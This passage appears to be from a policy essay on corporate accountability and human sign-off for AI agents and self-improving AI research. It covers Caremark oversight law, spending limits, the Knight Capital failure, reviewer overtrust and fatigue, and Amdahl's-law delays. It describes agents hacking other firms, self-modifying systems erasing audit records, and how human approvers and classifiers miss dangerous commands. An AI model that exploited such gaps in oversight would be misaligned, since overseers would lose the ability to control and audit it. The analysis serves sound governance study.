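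Glasscock also left open whether the duty of oversight covers ordinary business risk at all. Successful claims have nearly always involved a company that broke the law, whereas SolarWinds was the victim of a crime. An AI developer whose own agents break into other companies' computers is in a weaker position, because it cannot easily call itself the victim and its directors have no discretion to ignore computer-crime statutes. The shareholders would still have to show that the directors knew they were neglecting their duty.

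Holding directors liable for failed oversight remains hard even after a board has had repeated warnings. In January 2024 a panel blew off a Boeing 737 in flight because workers had removed its bolts during a repair and not put them back. Boeing had already had two fatal crashes and faced successful oversight litigation. After those crashes the board had created a safety committee, and managers presented on safety risks at every board meeting, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Wachtell Lipton Discusses Delaware Chancery Decision*. In August 2026 the Court of Chancery dismissed the new claims. The court required warnings "so clear that to ignore it implies a conscious disregard of duty", according to the summary in Mondaq's *Delaware Court Of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing*. It held that the directors had used their judgment about how to respond.

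The workers had also left no record of removing the bolts. An AI agent that changes a training program without logging the change creates much the same problem. At Boeing, the missing record did not make the directors liable. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers*, the ruling is stricter towards shareholders than other recent ones. But Bonadurer (2026), in *Delaware Court Denies Dismissal Of Caremark Oversight Claims In Teligent Case*, reports that the same court refused in September 2025 to dismiss oversight claims in a case about the company Teligent.

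Very few Caremark claims reach trial. The Blue Bell case did in March 2026, more than ten years after the outbreak. Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026) called a win for the directors highly probable, although their testimony about the reporting system had surprised the court.

### Systems that change their own code

*The Ungovernable Machine*, a March 2026 post from Stanford Law School, applies these cases to recursive self-improvement. It covers systems that make lasting changes to how they improve, get better at making such changes with each round, and do so with few human decision points. The post argues that boards of companies running such systems are already exposed to oversight claims.

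The post argues that each round of self-modification can overwrite the records that connect what a model does to a decision and to the person responsible for it. Managers then have nothing to audit and therefore nothing to report, and the directors have allowed their own means of oversight to disappear. The post blames this on design choices, such as switching off permanent logs to make a system faster or letting a model deploy its own code without a second approval. Companies make these choices because monitoring is expensive. The post infers that the failure is deliberate and that bad faith is therefore easier to argue.

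Deliberately spending less on monitoring does not by itself show bad faith. Almost every business decision is deliberate, and Delaware courts protect decisions that directors make honestly and on reasonable information. SolarWinds' shareholders alleged that the company had cut its investment in security, and the court treated that as a business decision. The post itself applies a stricter test when it discusses what a plaintiff must plead. Under that test, bad faith becomes arguable when directors are told that a particular design will make the system impossible to monitor and go ahead without requiring adequate controls. Few boards are likely to leave a record of doing this.

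The post also concedes that no court has held that control of self-modifying systems is mission critical, and that nobody had brought a case on that theory. It recommends human approval of sensitive actions, isolation of the system, and logs that nobody can alter, all taken from a voluntary framework that its author maintains. But it acknowledges that lacking any one of these is not by itself a failure of oversight, because courts defer to a board's choice among reasonable approaches. On the post's account of the law, a shareholder would therefore have little basis to sue a board that chose isolation and unalterable logs, left out the approvals, and had regular reports made to a committee.

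California's SB 53 strengthens the argument for the largest developers because it makes part of their internal risk management a legal obligation, and a board that knowingly ignored that obligation would look worse than one that misjudged a business risk. A medium-sized logistics company whose routing agent rewrites its scheduling code overnight seems unlikely to be a cleaner test case than a research laboratory, though the post says it might be. SB 53 doesn't apply to such a company, and a bad delivery schedule is an ordinary business risk, which is the same difficulty SolarWinds' shareholders faced.

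The post also discusses an academic proposal that could weaken the case for human approval. Two legal scholars, Helleringer and Möslein, argue that directors may come to count as poorly informed if they decide without the help of available AI tools, and they extend the argument to monitoring. No court has adopted it. If one did, a board might have to use more AI to monitor its AI systems.

As of May 2026, no Delaware court had ruled on an oversight claim about AI risk, according to *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026). Shareholders have since tried related claims in California's federal courts. One suit accuses Apple's leaders of knowingly using copyrighted material to develop its AI services (Konnath, 2026, *Apple Hit With Derivative Suit Over AI Copyright Infringement*). A November suit accuses Alphabet's board of ignoring "blazing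 red" warnings about unlawful training data (Eslinger, 2026, *Alphabet Board Accused Of Ignoring 'Blazing Red' AI Flags*). Both suits concern the data the companies used for their models and allege that the company broke the law, which is the kind of claim that has done best in Delaware.

Warnings about agents are now public too. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed with three other groups against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, cites reports that several developers were investigating dozens, then hundreds, then thousands of autonomous cyberattacks and similar events. These are allegations in a suit under a consumer-protection statute, and the plaintiffs are not shareholders. But if even a small part of them is right, no director of these companies can plausibly claim that the danger was unknown.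 A board that then asked for no reports and did nothing would be taking a real legal risk, while one that ordered tighter isolation and monthly reports would probably be safe, even if it never asked for a human to approve an agent's work.

### Authority to spend

The argument from accountability seems stronger when it rests on budget responsibility, because somebody has to pay for the computing and people are often stricter with money than with risks they have never seen. But companies long ago stopped asking senior people to approve most purchases. The board typically approves an annual budget and the largest commitments, and a written schedule sets how much everyone below it can commit. An engineer might be allowed to commit $10,000, a vice-president $1 million and the finance chief $50 million, with anything larger going to the board. These figures are invented and real ones vary widely,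 but in any such scheme each higher level approves far fewer purchases than the one below it.

An AI agent spends under the authority of the employee who runs it, because a schedule like this gives the agent no authority of its own. The employee answers for the agent's purchases just as they would for purchases on a company card. They can let the agent spend freely up to a set amount if the company allows that kind of delegation.

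American law on financial controls leaves room for this. Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires the managers of a public company to assess its internal control over financial reporting every year. At larger companies, an outside auditor must also report on those controls. Under the rules of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the controls must give reasonable assurance that the company spends money only as its managers and directors have authorised, and that it will prevent or promptly detect any unauthorised use of its assets that could materially affect its accounts.

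Spending can be "authorised" without a signature on each purchase. An older statute, the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977, requires public companies to have controls that ensure transactions follow management's "general or specific authorization". Signing a particular contract is specific authorisation. A manager gives general authorisation by setting a warehouse program to reorder stock whenever it falls below a certain level, and the program can then place thousands of orders without further approval. A standing limit on an AI agent is also general authorisation. An auditor would want to know who set the limit, whether the software enforces it, and whether anybody can change it without permission, but would have no reason to insist on a human signature for each job the agent runs.

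These rules also cover fewer decisions than they seem to. They apply to public companies, such as Alphabet and Meta, and a newly listed company need not include the assessment until its second annual report. They concern the reliability of the accounts. When a developer buys chips or signs a contract for cloud computing, it spends money, so the financial controls apply. When an agent uses chips the company already owns, the company may buy nothing except electricity. If the agent runs a useless experiment for a week, the main loss is the better experiment that could have run instead, which doesn't appear in the accounts. The rules therefore leave decisions about computing capacity largely to the developer's own management.

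### Who allots computing capacity

There is little public evidence on this, and most of it comes from the companies. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described in a 2025 podcast interview how his company allocated computing capacity. Senior executives, including Altman, divided the capacity between research and products, and the heads of research then divided their share among projects. A small staff moved chips between teams as projects ended. Brockman called the process "pain and suffering" because there was never enough for everybody. Senior people are evidently involved in these decisions, and scarcity explains their involvement better than fear of liability does. Giving one team more chips means taking them from another, so somebody with authority has to settle the dispute.

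Such decisions may not bind a company for long. In July 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of the computing capacity it had secured by then to a team working on the control of very capable AI. In 2024 Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the team's work, that the team never received close to that amount and that the company repeatedly refused its requests for more. People made both the promise and the refusals, but outsiders had no way to hold anyone accountable for the shortfall.

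Lower in the organization, software applies the decisions. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) describes two Meta research clusters where project owners negotiated shares of capacity and a scheduling program then decided which jobs ran and when. The scheduler could interrupt a job after two hours to make room for a more important one, and no job could run for longer than seven days. A researcher who submitted a job within those limits did not need a manager's approval. The scheduler would have worked the same way if an AI agent had submitted the job.

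There is less evidence about who may start a large training run. No frontier developer appears to have published a schedule showing who can approve a run of a given size. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework sets out who decides whether safeguards are good enough for release: an internal advisory group makes a recommendation, the company's leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them. It has no comparable procedure for deciding whether a run is worth its cost. The best evidence is indirect. Anthropic's chief executive himself announced the postponement of its next main training run, which suggests that top leaders decide on runs of that size. Ordinary rules on delegated spending would also leave such decisions to top leaders, without any special rule for AI.

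### What happens when limits fail

Stock trading shows how standing limits work when machines act too fast for people to approve each action. By 2010, computers were sending orders to American exchanges in thousandths of a second, and some brokers let customers trade through the broker's own connection without any checks. The SEC responded that November by adopting the Market Access Rule. A broker with access to an exchange must have controls that reject an order before it reaches the market if it would take the broker or its customer past a preset credit or capital limit. The controls must also block orders that look like mistakes because of their price or size, or because they duplicate earlier orders. With narrow exceptions, the broker must have direct and exclusive control over these checks.

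This rule doesn't require anyone to approve individual trades. People choose the limits, and the broker must review them at least once a year. The chief executive must then certify each year that the controls comply. That makes the chief executive accountable for a system that may handle millions of orders a day, even though he or she approves none of them. The rule, which relies on standing limits, is the closest thing in current law to a model for budget responsibility over AI agents.

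Less than two years later, this went badly wrong at Knight Capital, one of the largest traders in American shares. The SEC described the failure in its October 2013 order against the company. Knight was installing new trading code on eight servers, and a technician missed one of them. The new code reused a software switch that had once turned on a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. On the morning of August 1, 2012, customers' orders reached the server the technician had missed and activated Power Peg. The function was supposed to stop once it had bought or sold enough shares, but in 2005 Knight had moved the part of the program that kept count, so Power Peg kept sending orders.

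Knight's system made more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes while processing 212 small customer orders. The trades covered 154 stocks and more than 397 million shares. They left Knight with about $3.5 billion of shares that it did not want, and it had sold about $3.15 billion of shares that it did not own. Knight lost more than $460 million. It survived only because outside investors put in new money within days, and it merged with a competitor the following year. The SEC fined Knight $12 million.

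Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account that collected the unwanted shares, but it had not connected the limit to the software that sent the orders, so the orders continued after the account passed it. Staff were supposed to notice the problem on a monitoring screen, but the screen did not show the limits, gave no automatic alerts, and fell behind when trading was heavy. Before the market opened, Knight's systems had also sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error with Power Peg, and nobody acted on them. When engineers tried to fix the fault, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, and the old function started on those as well.

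Standing limits can still work if software enforces them. Knight's $2 million limit existed only on paper, and the firm relied on people watching a screen. If its software had refused orders beyond that limit, the loss would have been a tiny fraction of what it was. Having a person approve each trade would also have prevented the loss, but no firm could do Knight's business that way. A human decision would have been more useful when the new code was installed, since the SEC found that Knight had no written procedure requiring a second technician to check it.

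Developers who rent computing from cloud companies can easily repeat Knight's mistake. Google warns its cloud customers that setting a budget does not by itself cap spending. The budget sends an alert, and customers have to set up any shutdown themselves. A manager who sets a $100,000 budget for a group of agents and leaves them running overnight may get a much larger bill, despite the alerts.

### Signed spending mandates

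Payment companies are now building standing limits for agents that shop. Google announced its Agent Payments Protocol in September 2025 with more than 60 other organisations, including Mastercard and PayPal. It is meant to let a merchant or bank check that a customer authorised what an agent buys. The customer signs a "mandate", a digital record protected by cryptography so that any later change can be detected.

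The protocol allows both kinds of human decision. If the customer is present, the agent finds the goods and waits for the customer to sign a mandate for those exact items at that exact price. If the customer will be away, he signs a mandate in advance that states what the agent may buy, on what conditions and up to what price. The agent can then buy alone once the conditions are met. For example, somebody who wants concert tickets the moment they go on sale can authorise the purchase the night before.

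In each case the signature shows who is responsible, which is what a bank needs to know when a customer disputes a charge. The designers evidently did not think accountability for a payment requires a person to be present when it is made. Their protocol was made for buying goods, but a developer could use the same design internally to allocate computing capacity. A research manager would sign a mandate for an agent to use a set number of chips for a set number of days on a stated problem, and the scheduler would refuse anything beyond it.

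A mandate can't make the agent spend well. In a small 2025 test, Anthropic let a Claude model run a shop in its San Francisco office with a starting balance of about $1,000. The model stocked metal cubes after an employee asked for one, and sold many of them for less than it had paid. It also gave discounts to almost anyone who asked. By the time Anthropic published its results, the shop was worth less than $800. The small balance limited the loss, but nearly all the bad decisions were within the agent's authority.

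### One large run and many small experiments

How well limits work for AI research depends on how a developer divides its spending. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing used in AI, estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024. Most of that money went to experiments and other research rather than the final training runs of the models OpenAI released. If that is typical, a rule that people must approve every final run would not cover most of the budget.

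Many of those experiments are small. On Meta's two clusters, more than 90% of jobs fitted on a single server, yet together they took less than a tenth of the computing time. Jobs that used at least 256 chips took about two-thirds of the time on the larger cluster. A developer could therefore cover most of its capacity by having people approve a small minority of its jobs. Agents would lose very little freedom to experiment, because most experiments would be too small to need approval.

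Small jobs can add up, however, and agents can start them much faster than people can. If a company lets agents run any experiment that costs less than $5,000, a thousand agents that each run four a day could spend nearly $20 million a day without breaking the rule. Purchasing departments face the same problem when employees split a large order into several small ones to stay below the level at which a manager must sign. The Market Access Rule addresses it by requiring limits on the total as well as checks on each order. A research budget likewise needs a limit, enforced by the scheduler, on what all the agents together can use in a day or a week. Some researchers already spend enough to make this a practical matter. OpenAI's heaviest users of agents exceed $7,000 a day, a rate at which one person's agents would use $1.75 million worth of computing in a working year of 250 days.

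A large training run is different because most of the commitment comes at once. It can occupy tens of thousands of chips for months, during which the company can use them for little else. If the company stops the run halfway, it has nothing to show for the computing already used except the partly trained model, whatever that is worth. Managers also lack a long series of similar runs from which to work out a sensible limit, whereas a broker can draw on years of trading. A person with budget responsibility therefore has good reason to review the plan before approving the run, even if no law requires it.

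But this reason for requiring approval applies only when a run is large relative to the company's resources. A run that needed board approval when it took half of a developer's capacity may need only a research manager's once the developer has ten times as many chips, or once cheaper methods are available. If AI systems find ways to improve their successors through thousands of modest experiments, each well within an agreed limit, budget responsibility will require people to set the total and review the results, but the improvement itself can go on without them. If progress continues to depend on a few enormous runs, people will keep approving them as long as each takes a large share of the developer's resources.

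## Does a human sign-off provide real accountability?

A human sign-off provides real accountability only if the person signing could have recognised a bad request and refused it. Most approvals of AI agents' work probably fail that test, because the requests come too often for anyone to consider each one properly. Approvals of a few large steps, such as major training runs, are more likely to pass, although there is less evidence about them.

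### What an approver needs

A manager who approves a plan she does not understand can lose her job over it, but she cannot explain why approving it was reasonable. To do that, she needs information about what the AI system will do and what could go wrong, time to think, enough competence to spot a mistake, and the power to refuse.

Lawmakers have asked for much the same things, in Article 14 of the EU's AI Act and elsewhere. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and manuals from around the world. In those that called for "meaningful" oversight, overseers were supposed to understand how the algorithm worked, be able to override it, and weigh all the relevant information instead of relying on its answer. None of these policies defined "meaningful", so agencies had no standard for judging whether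 their own reviewers met the requirement.

An approver can have the power to refuse and still make a poor decision. The lawsuit alleges that OpenAI let testing resume before the Hugging Face breach. If so, whoever allowed it presumably had that power but too little information to use it well. An approver can also have formal power to refuse but be under pressure not to use it. An engineer may be allowed to reject agents' work, for example, but if that work counts towards her team's weekly target, she has a reason not to.

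### Trusting a machine that has just failed

*In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (Georgia Tech, 2016) describes a staged fire that tested whether people would trust a robot to lead them out of a building. Volunteers followed a machine labelled "Emergency Guide Robot", controlled by a hidden researcher, to a conference room, where they filled in a survey. For some of them, the robot first went into the wrong room and drove in circles. The researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke and set off the alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, the robot directed them to an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked doorway they had entered through.

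Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) report in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* that all 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, although half had just watched it perform badly. In further trials, the robot made obvious mistakes during the fire itself, and some people still followed it while others began to doubt it. Only these further trials included a room blocked by furniture, so the lawyer Htin overstates the result in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* when he writes that every participant followed the robot towards a blocked exit.

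The volunteers were mostly students, and they may have guessed that they were safe or thought they had to follow the robot to complete the experiment. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* reports that the researchers raised these possibilities themselves. Leaving a smoky building is also very different from reviewing an agent's work at a desk. The experiment is decent evidence that watching a machine fail does not reliably make people wary of it, but we can infer little from it about experts.

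Radiologists are a better comparison, because they review difficult material for a living. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms. Each image came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI product. To establish trust, the first 10 suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

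These radiologists had the image in front of them, relevant training and full authority to disagree. Experience helped, but even the most experienced got more than half of the images wrong when the suggestion was wrong. The suggestions were simulated and 12 of the 40 were wrong, which is probably more than any hospital would tolerate, so the percentages may not apply to real clinics. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* summarises a simulated study with a similar result, in which wrong AI advice made 223 health professionals less accurate than they were at baseline.

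*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in real clinics that compared the notes of doctors whose consultations a chatbot had helped to prepare with those of doctors who had no such help. A statistical classifier could barely tell the two sets apart, which suggests that the doctors were not simply copying the chatbot. But the doctors also saw the patients, whereas a research manager who reads only an agent's own summary of its plan has no other source of information. The comparison also cannot show whether the doctors would have caught a serious error.

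A high refusal rate does not show that an approver is refusing the right requests. Green cites evidence that American judges frequently overrode algorithmic recommendations to release defendants before trial, and that they often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

### Ninety-seven per cent approval

The largest test of approvals for AI agents comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which used to ask users by default before taking each action. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). By itself, this rate is weak evidence of careless review, because most of the requests are probably harmless and a careful reviewer would approve those too.

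To find out what people do when a request is dangerous, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission request changed to a plainly dangerous command, though approving it did no harm. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. About 17% refused when the command came early in a session, but only about 5% refused after 50 or more requests.

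Anthropic also ran the 1,053 commands through an automated classifier that blocks actions it labels harmful. It stopped 937. The testers caught only six that it missed, so adding their review would have raised the total only to 943.

Anthropic had an interest in the outcome, because it published these results while announcing that the classifier would replace manual approval as the default for most of its paying users. The testers were also working on code that wasn't theirs, and people protecting their own files may check more carefully. But even reviewers who caught three times as many dangerous commands would miss more than half of them. Anthropic found a smaller difference in real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those using the classifier. Users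 had chosen their own settings, so differences in their work may explain part of that gap.

People also approve less as they gain experience. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reproduces an earlier Anthropic study of how people use Claude Code. New users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with at least 750 sessions did so in more than 40%, according to a summary on the website jc-aiwiki. Over roughly the same range of experience, the rate at which users interrupted the agent rose from 5% to about 9%. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users step in when something looks unusual.

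These users are moving from human decision points to monitoring with a power to stop. That may be a sensible use of their attention, but the rise in interruptions does not prove that they are watching more closely. Someone who must approve every action can refuse a bad one, so they have less need to interrupt. The Greek Courier also reports Anthropic's caution that some people may just be changing the default settings to suit their preferences.

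Some users have stopped doing most of the checking. By June 2026, about half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let certain shell commands run without approval. Many of these rules were so broad that they allowed almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips permission requests. An organisation that counted on these approvals for accountability would have been relying on a step that many of its staff had switched off.

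### The moral crumple zone

A person who approves work that she cannot properly check may still take the blame when it goes wrong. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares her to a car's crumple zone, which collapses in a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator takes the blame for a system she had little control over, which protects the technology's reputation.

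Elish's oldest case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away, but the operators mistakenly thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, which made the accident much worse. The control room had no direct reading of the cooling water in a key tank, and the indicator the operators used instead was misleading. Managers had also known for weeks about a clogged pipe and had chosen not to shut down the reactor to deal with it. Early newspaper headlines nevertheless blamed human error, in the sense of errors by the operators rather than by the designers or managers.

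In March 2018 a self-driving Volvo that Uber was testing killed a woman walking her bicycle across a road in Arizona. Uber's software had failed to recognise her as a pedestrian, and the car's own emergency braking did not work while that software was driving. A safety driver sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary, but she was reportedly streaming a television programme. Htin recounts that Uber settled with the victim's family while prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. In 2023 the driver pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received probation.

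The driver bears some of the blame, since her only job was to monitor the car and she was apparently not doing it. But people are bad at monitoring a machine that nearly always works, and Uber designed a role that required it. Htin thinks the law makes this worse when it sets overseers up to fail by demanding oversight that no human can provide. He thinks courts should treat a company as negligent if it puts someone in the loop without designing the system around what people can do. Under the Learned Hand test, a reviewer who rarely catches anything is a poor precaution, even if she costs little.

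Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiation-therapy machine gave several patients massive overdoses while its screen indicated that it had not delivered the dose. Investigators traced the fault to the software, and the press blamed the computer. Elish notes that the technicians could learn of the malfunction only from patients who felt pain, and that the accidents became public only after months of inquiries. Someone who signs off an agent's plan is easier to blame, because a log will show that she saw the plan and let it proceed.

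Elish is writing about public blame. Legal liability will usually fall on the company, but the approver may still lose her job and reputation. The sign-off gives the public someone to punish, while the people who decided how much access to give the agents may never have to explain themselves.

### When a reviewer makes a bad system look safe

Green argues that requiring human oversight can do harm. If reviewers cannot catch an algorithm's errors, the requirement reassures people about a system that nobody should be using. It also moves responsibility from the leaders who chose the system to the staff who operate it.

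Green's clearest example is *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. The court knew of concerns about errors and bias but relied on judges to use their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this reasoning defeats itself, because the score is useless unless it changes some sentences, and if it does, it needs to be reliable in its own right.

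Detroit police wrongly arrested a man based on a facial-recognition match that was clearly incorrect. The police chief blamed the investigation, saying "it wasn't facial recognition that failed," and the department disciplined the detective and his commanding officer. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green considers the chief and the companies that supplied the technology more responsible than the detective, because they had chosen to put it into use.

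Green writes about government, but an AI developer could make the same mistake. Suppose a developer gives its agents access to a sensitive system only because an engineer must approve each command. If the engineer catches one dangerous command in seven, as Anthropic's testers did, the access adds a large risk that the approvals reduce only slightly, and the company would have been safer giving the agents no access.

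Human oversight can catch errors. Green cites one study in which staff who screened child-welfare reports in Pennsylvania overrode many of their tool's mistakes. He also doesn't want algorithms to run by themselves. He proposes that an agency justify in writing why it should use an algorithm at all, with evidence that any human review it relies on works, and then obtain public approval. Much of the accountability would then rest with the leaders who adopt a system. That seems right for AI developers too, whether or not the public has a say.

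### Reviewing wears reviewers down

So far the difficulty has been that people review machines badly. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that reviewers also get worse the longer they do it. The paper builds on an irony of automation that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more work a machine takes over, the less practice its operators get, and the less able they are to step in when it fails.

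Elish also discusses the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. Ice blocked the plane's airspeed sensors, and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots to fly the plane manually. The two junior pilots had spent most of their flying hours in Airbus aircraft, where pilots mainly monitor the systems. One of them raised the plane's nose when he needed to lower it, and all 228 people on board died. The alarms and the design of the controls added to the confusion, so lost skill was probably only part of the cause.

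Mitchell and colleagues expect a similar decline with AI agents. The user has to do her own task while supervising an agent that produces plans and actions faster than she can read them. She starts to take shortcuts, such as assuming that the agent will do what its plan says or that code is correct because it passes its tests. After enough shortcuts, she may no longer know the work well enough to judge it.

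The paper also describes a feedback loop that matters particularly in AI development, where companies often train models on signals of human approval. If tired reviewers accept confident summaries that are easy to skim, training could teach later models to write more of them.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* is a position paper with no new experiment, and some of its claims are better supported than others. Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands as their sessions went on, which fits the account of fatigue. But a decline over a single session does not show lasting damage to skills, and much of the evidence for lasting damage consists of early studies and programmers' accounts of their own work. People may also adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that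 the person must authorise. This difference explains why reviewing agents is harder, but it does not show that people could never learn to do it better.

They think better design could prevent much of the decline. A reviewer could write down her own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, so that it does not anchor her judgment. The agent could finish a logical unit of work and submit it all at once, after software has checked whatever needs no judgment. The company could plant known errors, much as Anthropic did in its experiment, and give reviewers who miss them a rest or more training. Reviewers could also take turns, regularly do the underlying work without AI, and never approve work they stand to benefit from.

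Some of these measures have drawbacks. Timing reviewers and testing them with planted errors is workplace surveillance, as the paper acknowledges, and early evidence suggests that people dislike tools that stop them from relying too heavily on AI. Green is more doubtful about training, because studies have found that it reduces automation bias without eliminating it. But he too sees promise in having people commit to a preliminary decision before they see the machine's answer.

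### Fewer decisions, better prepared

Even excellent reviewers could not keep up with a large group of agents. If a developer runs 1,000 agents and each asks for approval ten times a day, reviewing the requests at two minutes each takes 20,000 minutes, or about 333 hours, a day. That would require about 42 people working eight-hour shifts without breaks. Each would judge 240 requests a day, and Anthropic's testers were missing about 19 in 20 dangerous commands after the first 50 requests.

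A sensible developer would ask people for far fewer decisions. It could let software handle routine requests within standing limits and reserve human approval for steps that nobody can undo, such as deleting the only copy of some data or giving agents access to the internet. If only 20 of the 10,000 daily requests needed approval, staff could spend an hour on each, 30 times as long as before, for a total of 20 staff hours a day.

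Some evidence suggests that people take larger decisions more seriously. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject only 3% of individual permission requests but 39% of the plans the agent proposes. This suggests that users read plans before answering. It does not prove that they would catch a harmful plan, because they may reject plans they dislike rather than plans that are dangerous. An experiment with dangerous plans, like the one with dangerous commands, would be a better test. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure even with the classifier running.

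This approach depends on sorting the requests correctly. In the experiment, Anthropic's classifier missed 11% of the dangerous commands, even though they were plainly dangerous. An agent can also reach an irreversible result through many small steps, none of which seems to warrant an hour of review. Standing limits on the agents therefore have to be tight enough to contain whatever the sorting misses.

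The approver of a large step also needs evidence independent of the agent, such as test results from another team, and enough time to study it. Anthropic's 14-day wait on new frontier models could provide that time. With such evidence and a written record of her reasons, she could later explain why she went ahead, even if the decision turned out badly. But she can answer only for the requests that reach her. Whoever decides which steps need approval has more control over what the agents do than any individual reviewer, and should be accountable for the steps left out.

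## How much would human decision points slow AI that improves AI?

Human decision points could greatly slow AI-driven research if every round of improvement had to wait for one, because the waiting would limit the pace however fast the AI became. They would slow it much less if people approved larger pieces of work at a time, or if the AI had other useful work to do while it waited. No frontier developer appears to have published how long its work waits for approval. In the human involvement that OpenAI and Anthropic do report, people mostly supply skills that the models still lack, and the need for this should shrink as the models improve, regardless of who is accountable.

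### Amdahl's law

Speeding up one part of a process helps less and less as the other parts come to dominate. Gene Amdahl, a computer designer, made this point in 1967 about programs that run on several processors at once, and engineers call the resulting formula Amdahl's law. Suppose a job takes one unit of time and a share p of it can go faster. The rest, 1 − p, takes as long as before. If the share p runs s times as fast, it takes p/s, so the whole job takes (1 − p) + p/s. The speed-up is the old time divided by the new one:

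S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

However large s becomes, S cannot exceed 1/(1 − p).

In a hypothetical 100-day development cycle, coding, experiments and analysis take 80 days and waiting for people to make decisions takes 20. If AI does the work ten times faster, the 80 days become 8 and the cycle takes 28 days. The cycle is then 3.6 times as fast, and waiting has grown from 20% of it to 71%. If AI does the work a hundred times faster, the cycle still takes 20.8 days. However fast the AI works, the cycle can never run more than 5 times as fast as it originally did, because the 20 days of waiting remain.

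At this point, shortening the waits helps more than improving the machines. If the company cuts the waiting from 20 days to 5, the cycle takes 13 days and runs 7.7 times as fast as the original. It may be able to do this without giving up any decisions. Suppose the 20 days consist of four decisions, and each request sits in a manager's inbox for four and a half days before she spends half a day studying it. If she opened each request after three-quarters of a day, the waiting would fall to 5 days, and she would still have half a day to study each one. A company that wants both speed and accountability should therefore start by reducing the time requests wait to be opened.

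### Working while waiting

The calculation so far assumes that work stops until the decision arrives. If the 8 days of AI work can continue during the 20 days of waiting, the cycle takes 20 days and runs 5 times as fast, the same as with infinitely fast machines that had to wait for the decision. Agents could prepare the next step on the assumption that the manager will agree, and discard the work if she refuses. This works well for requests that people nearly always approve, but badly for a large training run, because starting early would use up computing that is most of what the manager is being asked to approve.

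Agents can also switch to other work. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI required staff to run its new model Astra in more secure research environments after early evidence that the model might have dangerous hacking abilities. Over the following week, in the training workloads the company analysed, the computing capacity allotted to models of Astra's class fell by 59.2%. The capacity allotted to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the drop.

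This was a security restriction rather than a wait for approval, and the figures do not show whether the substitute work was as valuable. Researchers presumably had reasons for preferring Astra. But a team that moves to its second-best project while the best one is held up loses only the difference in value between them. Waiting for approval also adds no delay if the work would have been held up anyway. If an experiment has to wait a week for chips, a manager can use that week to decide whether it should run.

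The ceiling of 5 also assumes that every 80 days' worth of work needs its own 20 days of decisions. Ten of the original cycles would have taken 1,000 days. If managers approve all ten cycles' work together, agents that are ten times as fast can do it in 80 days, for a total of 100 with the 20 days of waiting. That is ten times as fast as before, or twice the ceiling. A standing limit has the same effect as approving the cycles together. The arithmetic assumes that deciding about ten cycles takes no longer than deciding about one, but a manager who takes no longer over ten times as much work will probably understand it less well.

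How often work has to stop for approval can matter more than how long the reviewer spends on each decision. Suppose an agent runs ten two-hour experiments, each of which depends on the result of the one before. Without approvals, it finishes in 20 hours. If a researcher has to approve each result and does so the next morning, the experiments take about ten days, even if she spends only a few minutes on each.

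### When each round speeds up the next

Amdahl's law takes the speed of the machines as given. In recursive self-improvement, that speed depends on earlier rounds of improvement, so a delay in one round also delays later ones. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) models this loop. Researchers find better algorithms, which reduce the computing needed to train a model of a given ability. The developer can then use the same amount of computing to train a more capable model, which helps researchers find further improvements.

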